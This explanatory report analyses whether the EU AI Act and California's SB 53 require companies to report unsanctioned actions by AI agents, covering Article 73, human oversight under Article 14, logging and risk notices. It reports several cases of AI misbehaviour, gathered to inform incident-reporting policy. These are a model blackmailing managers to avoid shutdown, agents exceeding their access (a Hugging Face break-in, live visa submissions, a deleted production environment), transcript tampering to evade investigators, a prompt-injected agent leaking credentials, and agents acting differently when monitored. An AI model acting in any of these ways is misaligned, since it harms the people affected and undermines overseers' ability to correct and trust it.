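# Do the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of unsanctioned actions by AI agents?

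## Unsanctioned agent actions and the laws that might require a report

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little human direction, using tools to take a series of actions such as running code or sending messages. Companies use agents to write software and run parts of their business, and individuals use them for everyday errands. Sometimes an agent does something that nobody asked for or allowed.

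The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require certain AI companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Whether either law covers an agent's unsanctioned action depends mostly on what the action led to and who built the system.

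"Agent" is not a legal term in the EU. In its question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that people use the word inconsistently, and it applies two terms that the Act does define. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The finished product, with its interface, usually counts as an AI system. The rules for both then apply. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that legislators drafted the Act before highly capable agents existed. They think it applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice.

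### What makes an action unsanctioned

An agent's action is unsanctioned when neither its developer, nor its user, nor the business that deploys it instructed or permitted the action. The agent may break an instruction, for example by editing a customer database that an engineer told it to leave alone. It may exceed a permission, for example by opening folders outside the one its user shared with it. It may also do its assigned job by means nobody approved, often because nobody thought to rule them out.

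The use of unapproved means is the hardest kind of unsanctioned action to foresee. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed Claude in a simulated company with access to internal emails and gave it a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut the agent down. Claude threatened to disclose unrelated personal information, also from the emails, unless they cancelled the shutdown. It had the goal right but pursued it by means that no reasonable user would have intended. Gardhouse and Oueslati also describe a real case from February 2026, in which an agent using the software OpenClaw wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project.

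Misuse is a separate matter, because there a person chooses the act. A criminal who orders an agent to break into a network gets what he ordered, and the action has its user's sanction however unlawful it is. Planted instructions are a harder case. In one incident that Gardhouse and Oueslati report, an attacker hid commands in a webpage, and an agent browsing on someone's behalf followed them and sent that person's login details to an outside server. The user permitted none of this, so a literal reading of the definition would let it in. It still belongs with misuse, since the attacker picked the act and used the agent as an instrument. (The AI Act has a wider term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.)

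Plain error is a separate category, in which the agent does badly something it had permission to do. Anthropic once had Claude run a small office vending machine and told it to choose stock, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a PlayStation 5. These were bad decisions by an agent with authority to set prices. Claude also proposed to deliver products in person, and when someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Nothing in its instructions for running the shop covered that, and it is much closer to an unsanctioned action.

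Outsiders cannot always tell whether an agent made an error or took an unsanctioned action. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, and a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service followed. Whether the deletion was an error or an unsanctioned action depends on what permissions Kiro's operators had set and what they had told it to do, and the outage alone does not show either. An authority will usually need the company's own records to determine whether an agent had authorisation.

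### Harmful, harmless and beneficial results

Unsanctioned actions can also differ in outcome, and may be harmful, harmless or beneficial. In a harmful case, a hospital's agent that is allowed only to propose changes to the operating schedule might cancel a dozen operations itself to clear a backlog, causing one patient lasting injury from the delay. In a harmless case, a software company's agent that cannot reach a test server might log in with an employee's password, run its test and log out, leaving everything as it was. In a beneficial case, a retailer's agent with permission only to read and summarise security logs could detect an intruder and lock the intruder's account, keeping customers' card details safe.

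The outcome of an unsanctioned action depends partly on luck. The borrowed password could just as easily have led to a crashed server, even if the agent had done the same thing and its developer had contained it equally well. The retailer's agent was useful that day, but it has shown that it will lock accounts without permission, and the next account may be the finance director's.

An action's results also affect who finds out about it. An injured patient has a reason to complain, but the harmless login leaves no victim to do so. This matters because companies do not detect every incident automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such reports are likely to be much rarer when nobody feels any effect.

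### Whom the laws bind and who receives the reports

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but someone running an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. High-risk systems are those in certain regulated products, or with an intended use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Many agents fall into neither group. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, in the member states where the incident occurred. Under the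 European Commission's *Article 75*, however, the report generally goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system built on it. The same applies to systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Article 73 duty is not yet in force. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

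Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models and whose effects could spread widely through the EU. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the duty as arising when the development or use of the model causes a serious incident. The duty already applies, and the Commission has been able to investigate and fine these providers since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

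SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined in the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but every frontier developer must report incidents. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must also accept them from members of the public. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act has adopted SB 53's list of reportable events, so the list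 also matters outside California.

One agent can involve several of these roles. Suppose a start-up builds a recruitment agent on a model it licenses from an AI laboratory, and a supermarket chain uses the agent to sift job applications. The supermarket is the deployer. The start-up is the provider of a high-risk system and would report to a national authority. The laboratory is the provider of the model. It would report to the AI Office if the model carries systemic risk, and to Cal OES, as a frontier developer, if the model passes the computing threshold. If the laboratory had built and sold the recruitment agent itself, the Article 73 report would go to the AI Office too.

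The supermarket may well be the first to see the agent misbehave. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen an existing gap in knowledge between the model's maker, which has most of the technical expertise, and the businesses further down the chain, which understand the setting in which the agent works. The maker cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools. Requiring the maker to report incidents may therefore do little unless the businesses down the chain pass information about them back to it.

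### What sets off a duty to report

Both AI Act duties apply to a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four listed harms, such as a death. SB 53 lists four types of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm. The deception category doesn't, but it covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

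None of these provisions requires a report simply because an action was unauthorised. SB 53 comes closest. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if there is also a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

An unsanctioned action therefore has to be reported only if it meets some other criterion, such as causing harm. An approved action can also require a report. If a high-risk system did exactly what its operators approved and killed someone through a malfunction, it would fall under Article 73 once that article applies. How much this matters depends on how many unsanctioned actions cause no harm, and the two laws treat those actions differently. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the EU definition rests mainly on harm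 that has already happened and leaves out near misses, while SB 53's deception category can make an event reportable before any harm occurs.

### Why governments want reports

Testing before release cannot find every fault because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, models behave unexpectedly in the field, attackers probe them, and users find purposes for them that no tester imagined. Research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite suggests that agents can also appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. If so, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems, and records of what agents do in actual use become more valuable.

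The official reasons for requiring reports are similar. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an "early warning system" that helps authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers, and to some extent users, accountable. The Commission's announcement of the draft, *AI Act* (2025), also cites quick action and public trust. In SB 53, the California legislature put more weight on monitoring the technology itself. Timely reports are meant to let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

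To inform policy, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. The state's Department of Technology must separately advise each year on whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" need updating. The department is not required to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

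These purposes do not all require the same reports. An authority needs to know about an injury to hold a company accountable for it. Early warning depends on patterns, and a series of cases in which agents borrowed passwords without causing harm could precede a damaging one. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also note that staff have to check each alert, so a large volume of alerts is a burden.

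### What each kind of evidence can show

The wording of the two laws and the official guidance on it show what the laws could cover, but leave room for argument, particularly over words such as "indirectly" and "materially". In 2026, for example, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the AI Act made this break-in reportable but may not cover future incidents. No authority has to follow this scholar's reading.

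Official decisions carry more weight because they show what regulators treat as covered in a real incident, but they are scarce. Article 73 does not yet apply, so there can be no decisions enforcing it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the AI Act requires that what providers submit under Article 55 be kept confidential. The lack of public statements from a regulator is therefore poor evidence that no company filed a report.

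Changing one fact at a time in a hypothetical case, such as whether the hospital's patient was hurt or whether the agent concealed the borrowed password, helps show which actions each law covers. This also works for harmless and beneficial actions, which may never lead to an official decision. The answers depend on how the statute is read, and a regulator or court could read it differently.

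## Article 73: serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems

Article 73 requires a report about an agent's unsanctioned action only if the agent is a high-risk system and the action led to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49). Most general coding and office agents are not high-risk systems, so Article 73 does not apply to them even when their actions cause one of those harms.

### Which agents are high-risk

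The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in infrastructure such as transport. An agent that writes code, answers email or books travel is not among them. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose". The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

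Suppose a shop manager asks a general office agent to clear a full inbox, and it rejects forty job applicants because their emails were there. The agent has made hiring decisions, which legislators considered sensitive enough to regulate, but this does not make it a recruitment system, because its provider never offered it for hiring. Systems are classified in advance, based on documents, and an unsanctioned action is by definition one the documents did not provide for.

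The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the category further. Under its recitals, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation have no safety function. A power company's agent that drafts maintenance orders to save time would therefore have none, even if a bad order could cause an accident.

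*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example of what falls outside Article 73. In a test, Anthropic wanted a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

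Article 73 would not have required a report even if the website had belonged to an EU country's consulate. The high-risk uses in migration include systems that authorities use to examine visa applications, but this model was filling them in. The same would be true if the consulate had processed the forms and a genuine applicant had been harmed as a result, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. Article 2(8) may also exclude the incident, since it exempts testing before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic had planned a test on a practice copy, and it is arguable whether the exemption still applies when the agent moves the test onto a live website.

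### The status of the Commission's guidance

The European Commission's draft guidance gives the fullest official explanation of "serious incident". The Commission released it for consultation in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) reported that the final version should apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one by early December 2026. The draft still has placeholders where examples should go, and its interpretation of the Act may change. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* summarises.

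### "An incident or malfunctioning"

The Act does not define "incident". In the draft, the European Commission describes one as an unplanned deviation in performance. A system malfunctions when one of its functions does not perform as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The Commission does not distinguish strictly between the two, and its examples of either include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

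An agent that exceeds its instructions while all its parts work may not be malfunctioning. For example, a software firm might sell banks an agent that assesses loan applications from the documents applicants upload. If an applicant leaves out a payslip, the agent might find a password in another attachment, log in to the applicant's payroll account and get the payslip. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so if the assessment was accurate, the agent performed well by that definition.

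The better reading is that the agent malfunctioned. "Intended purpose" includes the specific context and conditions of use, so if the provider's documentation describes an agent that works only from uploaded documents, an agent that searches elsewhere is not performing as intended. The weakness of this reading is its dependence on what the provider chose to write. A firm that advertises an agent able to "find whatever it needs" has promised less restraint, and a bank's own stricter instruction is not part of the firm's documentation. Even then, the login could count as unexpected behaviour and so as an incident. This part of the definition will probably exclude few unsanctioned actions, far fewer than the requirement of harm will.

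### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

Under the Commission's test, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would probably not have occurred without it. Article 73(2) requires the provider to report once such a link is reasonably likely, even if it is not proven.

An incident can count as serious even if the AI system causes the harm indirectly. In the draft's examples, a person usually acts on the system's output, such as a doctor who gives the wrong treatment after relying on a faulty analysis of a scan, or an employer who considers only the candidates whom a biased tool let through. Latham & Watkins takes these examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. Causation is often easier to show with agents, because the agent takes the step that a doctor or employer would otherwise take.

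The Commission limits reporting to incidents that occur while the system is in use for its intended purpose or under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it excludes incidents that stem from wrong and unexpected use by the people operating the system. A provider could rely on this exclusion if a deployer gave an agent far wider access than the manual recommended, but its success would depend on how predictable the mistake was. If customers routinely grant an agent full access because the setup screen makes this the easiest choice, the provider would struggle to call it unexpected.

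Harm that arises from several agents interacting is harder to fit under Article 73. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission drafted its guidance with one system and one occurrence in mind. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without explicit coordination, and they want the Commission to recognise in its guidance that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction.

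The objection is right about some cases but too strong for others. Suppose an emergency service's triage agent acts on false data from another company's records agent, and a patient dies who would have lived if either agent had not erred. Under the Commission's test, both errors are causes. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also mentions interaction with other AI systems. The test fails in cases like the fuel market, where prices might well have risen even if any one of the algorithms had been removed, so no single provider's system would count as a cause.

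Small harms that build up over time can also go unreported. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gomez and colleagues compared the AI Act with SB 53 and found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Without one, a hundred small intrusions by the same agent would count as separate events, and none would be reportable.

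### The four harms

**Death or serious harm to health.** The Commission sets a fairly low threshold for serious harm to health. A longer hospital stay is enough, as is temporary impairment of a bodily function or surgery to prevent it. Serious psychological illness also qualifies if it keeps someone from significant everyday activities. Suppose an agent that was only permitted to rank emergency calls redirected an ambulance on its own initiative, and the patient left waiting then needed intensive care. That harm might meet the threshold. The same redirection would not be a serious incident if the patient had recovered as quickly as they would have without the delay.

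**Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the second condition is very demanding. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the permanent loss of a power substation that would take years to replace, and the loss of a satellite. The 13-hour cloud outage that followed the deletion by Amazon's agent Kiro would not qualify, because the service came back. The example most relevant to software agents is the loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore. To cause such a loss, an agent would probably have to destroy the backups as well as the live data. The Commission wants an initial report even if the provider cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible.

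**Infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights.** Of the four harms, only this one is not qualified by the word "serious", and read literally it would cover a great many unsanctioned actions. The loan agent that logged in to a payroll account very likely breached EU data protection law, which is intended to protect a fundamental right. That login alone could therefore be a serious incident, even though the applicant got the loan and never noticed.

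The Commission rejects this reading. It argues that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports that required no action. In its view, infringements should be reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* concludes that one-off or minor violations would not count. But the phrase "on a large scale" is not in the Act, and a court could take a wider view. The draft is also not entirely consistent, since one of its examples of indirect causation is a single person wrongly refused a loan. This is the most important open question about the definition for actions that leave no visible damage.

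**Serious harm to property or the environment.** The Commission considers property damage serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The property's cultural value, the permanence of the damage and its effect on people's livelihoods also matter. These criteria are much easier to apply to a warehouse robot that wrecks a delivery van than to an agent that deletes a database or sends money to the wrong account, and the Commission does not explain whether data or money counts as property. For environmental harm, it considers the area's prior condition and how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is. An agent that released untreated sewage into a river without authorisation could meet this standard.

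The Act also refers to a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission treats a widespread infringement as reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so the words "likely to harm" do not by themselves extend reporting to actions that have not yet hurt anyone.

### An agent on the reportable side

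The start-up's recruitment agent, which the supermarket chain uses to sift applications, shows how the elements combine. Suppose the start-up launches it in 2028 and states in the instructions that it ranks applicants and leaves every rejection to staff. When a backlog builds up, the agent starts sending rejections itself. It rejects 3,000 applicants for having gaps in their employment history, and most of them are women returning from maternity leave.

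Sorting job applications is a high-risk use. The agent departed from the conditions in its provider's documentation, which counts as an incident or malfunction. Without that departure, the rejections would not have gone out, and they put women at a disadvantage on a large scale, much as in the Commission's recruitment example. The start-up would therefore have to report the incident.

Now suppose the agent rejected only people whom the staff would have rejected anyway. It would have exceeded its permission in the same way, but nobody would have suffered discrimination. The start-up might still have to report an infringement, because EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are made by a machine alone, and the agent made 3,000 such decisions without a human. If that argument failed, the start-up would have nothing to report under Article 73.

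### Who reports, and to whom

The start-up would report to the national market surveillance authority. If it did not know where the incident occurred, the Commission would have it use the supermarket's business location to determine which authority to notify. Under Article 26(5), a deployer such as the supermarket that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer in that time, its obligations pass to the deployer. This could matter a good deal when a small firm that built an agent has gone out of business.

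Article 26(5) also covers risks that have not yet led to harm. If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Article 20 places a similar duty on a provider that learns of such a risk. A harmless unsanctioned action could trigger either duty if it revealed a continuing danger. The report would then concern the danger, and the company could decide that an isolated login did not pose one.

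The authority must act within seven days of a provider's report and notify the Commission of the incident whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect them. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Latham & Watkins.

When one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, incident reports go to the AI Office. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to Article 75(1a). The Omnibus gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority for these systems, including inspections and orders to retain data.

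National authorities remain responsible for supervising agents that smaller firms build on another company's model. If such an agent takes an unsanctioned action, the cause may lie in the underlying model. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

### Sectors with their own reporting rules

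Two paragraphs of Article 73 limit which harms companies must report under the AI Act if they already report to another regulator. Under Article 73(10), providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, must file an AI Act report only for infringements of fundamental rights. Under Article 73(9), the same limit applies to providers of systems in the eight listed areas who have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law.

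In the draft, the Commission reads Article 73(9) to mean that providers of high-risk systems for energy, water, traffic and digital infrastructure need to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because EU laws on cybersecurity and critical entities already cover those sectors. One of its examples is an agent-like system that sheds electrical load and systematically cuts off low-income areas. Read literally, this would exempt most infrastructure harm from reporting under Article 73. But the exemption in the Act is for providers that are themselves subject to those other laws, and a software company that sells an agent to a water utility may not be. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission expects such a provider to treat a customer's cybersecurity report as a sign of a serious incident if the disruption is irreversible. That makes sense only if the provider still has to report infrastructure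 harm.

Sector rules can still require reports of unsanctioned actions that Article 73 doesn't cover. The EU's coordination group of national medical-device regulators (MDCG, 2023) explains that the seriousness of a device incident depends on its health outcome "or potential outcome". The NIS2 cybersecurity rules cover incidents that could cause severe operational disruption, and critical entities must report events that could significantly disrupt essential services. If an agent shut down a pumping station without permission and an engineer overrode it in time, the incident might require a report from the water company under those rules but none from the agent's provider under the AI Act.

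Article 73 does not apply to some products, including cars and aircraft. The Omnibus added machinery to this group, but the Commission must write requirements that reflect Article 73 into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The 2025 draft still lists machinery as covered, so it is out of date on this point.

### What is reportable before December 2027

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the date in the Act's original timetable, which the Omnibus did not change. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus did postpone most of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. That chapter contains the requirements for high-risk systems, the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk.

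Article 73 therefore applies, but no systems yet count as high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) makes it very difficult to argue that the list of uses already in the Act can define high-risk systems for Article 73 before Article 6 takes effect. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect only if the systems' designs change significantly on or after that date. Every agent now on sale for a listed use falls under this rule, so its provider owes no Article 73 report today.

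Under the same rule, a hiring agent launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely if its design never changed significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Few agents stay the same for long, so whether Article 73 applies may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. The Act's closest defined term, "substantial modification", covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that planned for regular model upgrades in that assessment might argue that none of them is a substantial modification.

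Before the new dates, a company may still have to report an agent's unsanctioned action under other rules. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a duty to report, and Herbosch notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. The rules on medical devices, cybersecurity, financial services and personal data breaches also apply, whether or not AI was involved. If a hospital's agent exposed patient files before then, the hospital might have to notify the data protection authority, but the company that built the agent would not have to report it under Article 73.

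## Article 14: human oversight and what it brings to light

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can watch them in use, notice when something goes wrong and step in. This can help a company notice unsanctioned actions that it could not otherwise report, but Article 14 does not require it to report them. If a supervisor sees an agent do something nobody permitted and stops it, the oversight has worked as intended, and the company must inform an authority only if another article requires it, under that article's own conditions. Like the Act's other design requirements for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

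### What the provider must build

The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that acts alone needs more measures than a tool that drafts suggestions. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to put in place.

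Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list is easiest to apply to a system that produces one result at a time, such as a credit score that a bank clerk can check before a letter goes out. It is harder to apply to an agent, which may take several hundred steps in the time the clerk takes to read one file.

Suppose that in 2028 the start-up's documentation describes the recruitment agent it sells to the supermarket chain as ranking applicants from their application forms alone and emailing them interview times. But when the agent finds an unexplained gap in someone's work history, it starts emailing former employers to ask about the gap, without instructions or permission to do so.

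Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This provision comes closest to covering unsanctioned actions as such, because an action can be unexpected without doing any harm. The supermarket's personnel staff cannot read every step the agent takes, so they need an alert, perhaps whenever it writes to someone who is not an applicant. Most of the steps before the email look ordinary: the agent opens a form, notices a gap and looks up a company's address. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes this kind of gradual drift as the common failure in realistic tests. In one study it cites, a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance.

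Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The Act particularly mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions. An agent that acts by itself leaves fewer such decisions to people, but the problem returns if the agent has to ask for approval. A personnel officer who has approved 200 batches of messages may approve the next without reading it. Perez notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, but not to ensure that they check each request properly.

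Under point (c), overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly. An agent's output includes its actions, and a log entry reading "email sent" is of little use unless the overseer can find out who received the email, what it contained and why the agent sent it. The agent's reason is the hardest of these to establish. Many models produce a readable chain of reasoning, but Perez reports that researchers consider it a fragile source of evidence that may disappear.

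Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The supermarket can restore an earlier ranking but cannot take back an email that a former employer has read. Perez therefore proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a message for release or keeping a deleted file recoverable. The delay would apply only where the potential harm justified it.

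Point (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and stopping one may leave the others running. If the start-up stopped the model from producing anything new, queued emails could still go out. The Act does not define a safe state. For a recruitment agent halted halfway through reviewing applications, it might mean that no messages are waiting to go out and that no applicant has been rejected by default.

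Article 14 rarely requires a person to approve a system's actions before they take effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt. A provider could therefore comply with Article 14 while selling an agent that sends every email without asking for approval, provided people can oversee the agent effectively.

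### From the log to the provider

Suppose the oversight works, and a personnel officer sees that the agent has written to 40 former employers and stops it. All 40 replied only to confirm employment dates, and no applicant moved up or down the list. Whether an authority learns of this depends on a series of duties, starting with record-keeping.

High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* ties this to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring. It does not require a record of every action, so a start-up that did not expect its agent to email employers might log changes in the ranking but not outgoing mail, and the emails could go unnoticed.

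Agents may also tamper with their records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Brömme proposes storing digital fingerprints of important records outside the agent's environment, so that anyone can later check whether a record has changed. This would help establish what happened if the system had recorded the event, but not whether the company had to report it.

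Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the supermarket itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the agent according to its instructions for use, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If an applicant learns eight months later that the agent wrote to her old manager, the record may be gone.

The supermarket must notify an authority if it observes a serious incident or certain risks. Otherwise, it need only inform the provider "where relevant", to support the provider's monitoring. If the supermarket regards the 40 emails as odd but harmless, it might tell only the start-up. This is the first point at which a harmless action can go unreported to the authority.

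Under the text in SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), a provider must also actively collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The start-up should therefore record the emails in an internal file and find out why the agent sent them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can demand full access to documentation, but an authority that doesn't know about the emails has little reason to ask for this file.

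The start-up may again have no duty to report a harmless action to the authorities, even if it concludes that its product is defective. Suppose it finds that the agent should have alerted staff before writing to an outsider, and that the design therefore did not meet Article 14. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. It must inform the market surveillance authorities only if the system also presents a risk.

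### When a harmless action reveals a risk

Unlike Article 73, the risk route can apply before anyone has suffered harm, because the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (quoted in SpringLex's *Article 79 Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems*).

The 40 emails could qualify because they suggest that the agent will disclose an applicant's plans to outsiders whenever a form is unclear. The next recipient could be a manager whom the applicant had accused of harassment. Across thousands of applications, such disclosures pose a plausible risk to privacy and data protection, and perhaps to someone's safety. If the start-up accepts that this risk exists, it must investigate and inform the authority, even though no serious incident has occurred.

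Article 79 limits this route to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It borrows the idea of a "product presenting a risk" from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which requires the potential harm to exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. If the agent had instead given itself administrator rights on the supermarket's stock-control system, the danger would be mainly to the company's business, so neither the start-up nor the supermarket would be likely to have to notify an authority under these provisions, even if they found the incident alarming.

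The deployer's duty is further limited to cases where use "in accordance with the instructions" may create a risk. If the supermarket had connected the agent to an email account against the manual's instructions, it could argue that it owed no risk notice. The start-up could not make that argument as easily, because Article 20 has no such condition.

Much also depends on the companies' own judgement. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger because the provider writes the instructions, and the deployer has no independent way to find risks that remain when it follows those instructions. A company that wants to avoid an inspection has a reason to dismiss 40 emails as unimportant.

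The start-up might also fix the problem first, say by removing the agent's access to email that afternoon, and conclude that there is no longer a risk to report. It probably still has to notify the authority if the agent presented a risk when the start-up became aware of it, because Article 20(2) requires the notice to describe "any relevant corrective action taken". That wording makes sense only if a provider must sometimes report a problem it has already begun to fix.

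If the authority has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it does not, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Perez points out that under Article 82 an authority can also require action when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

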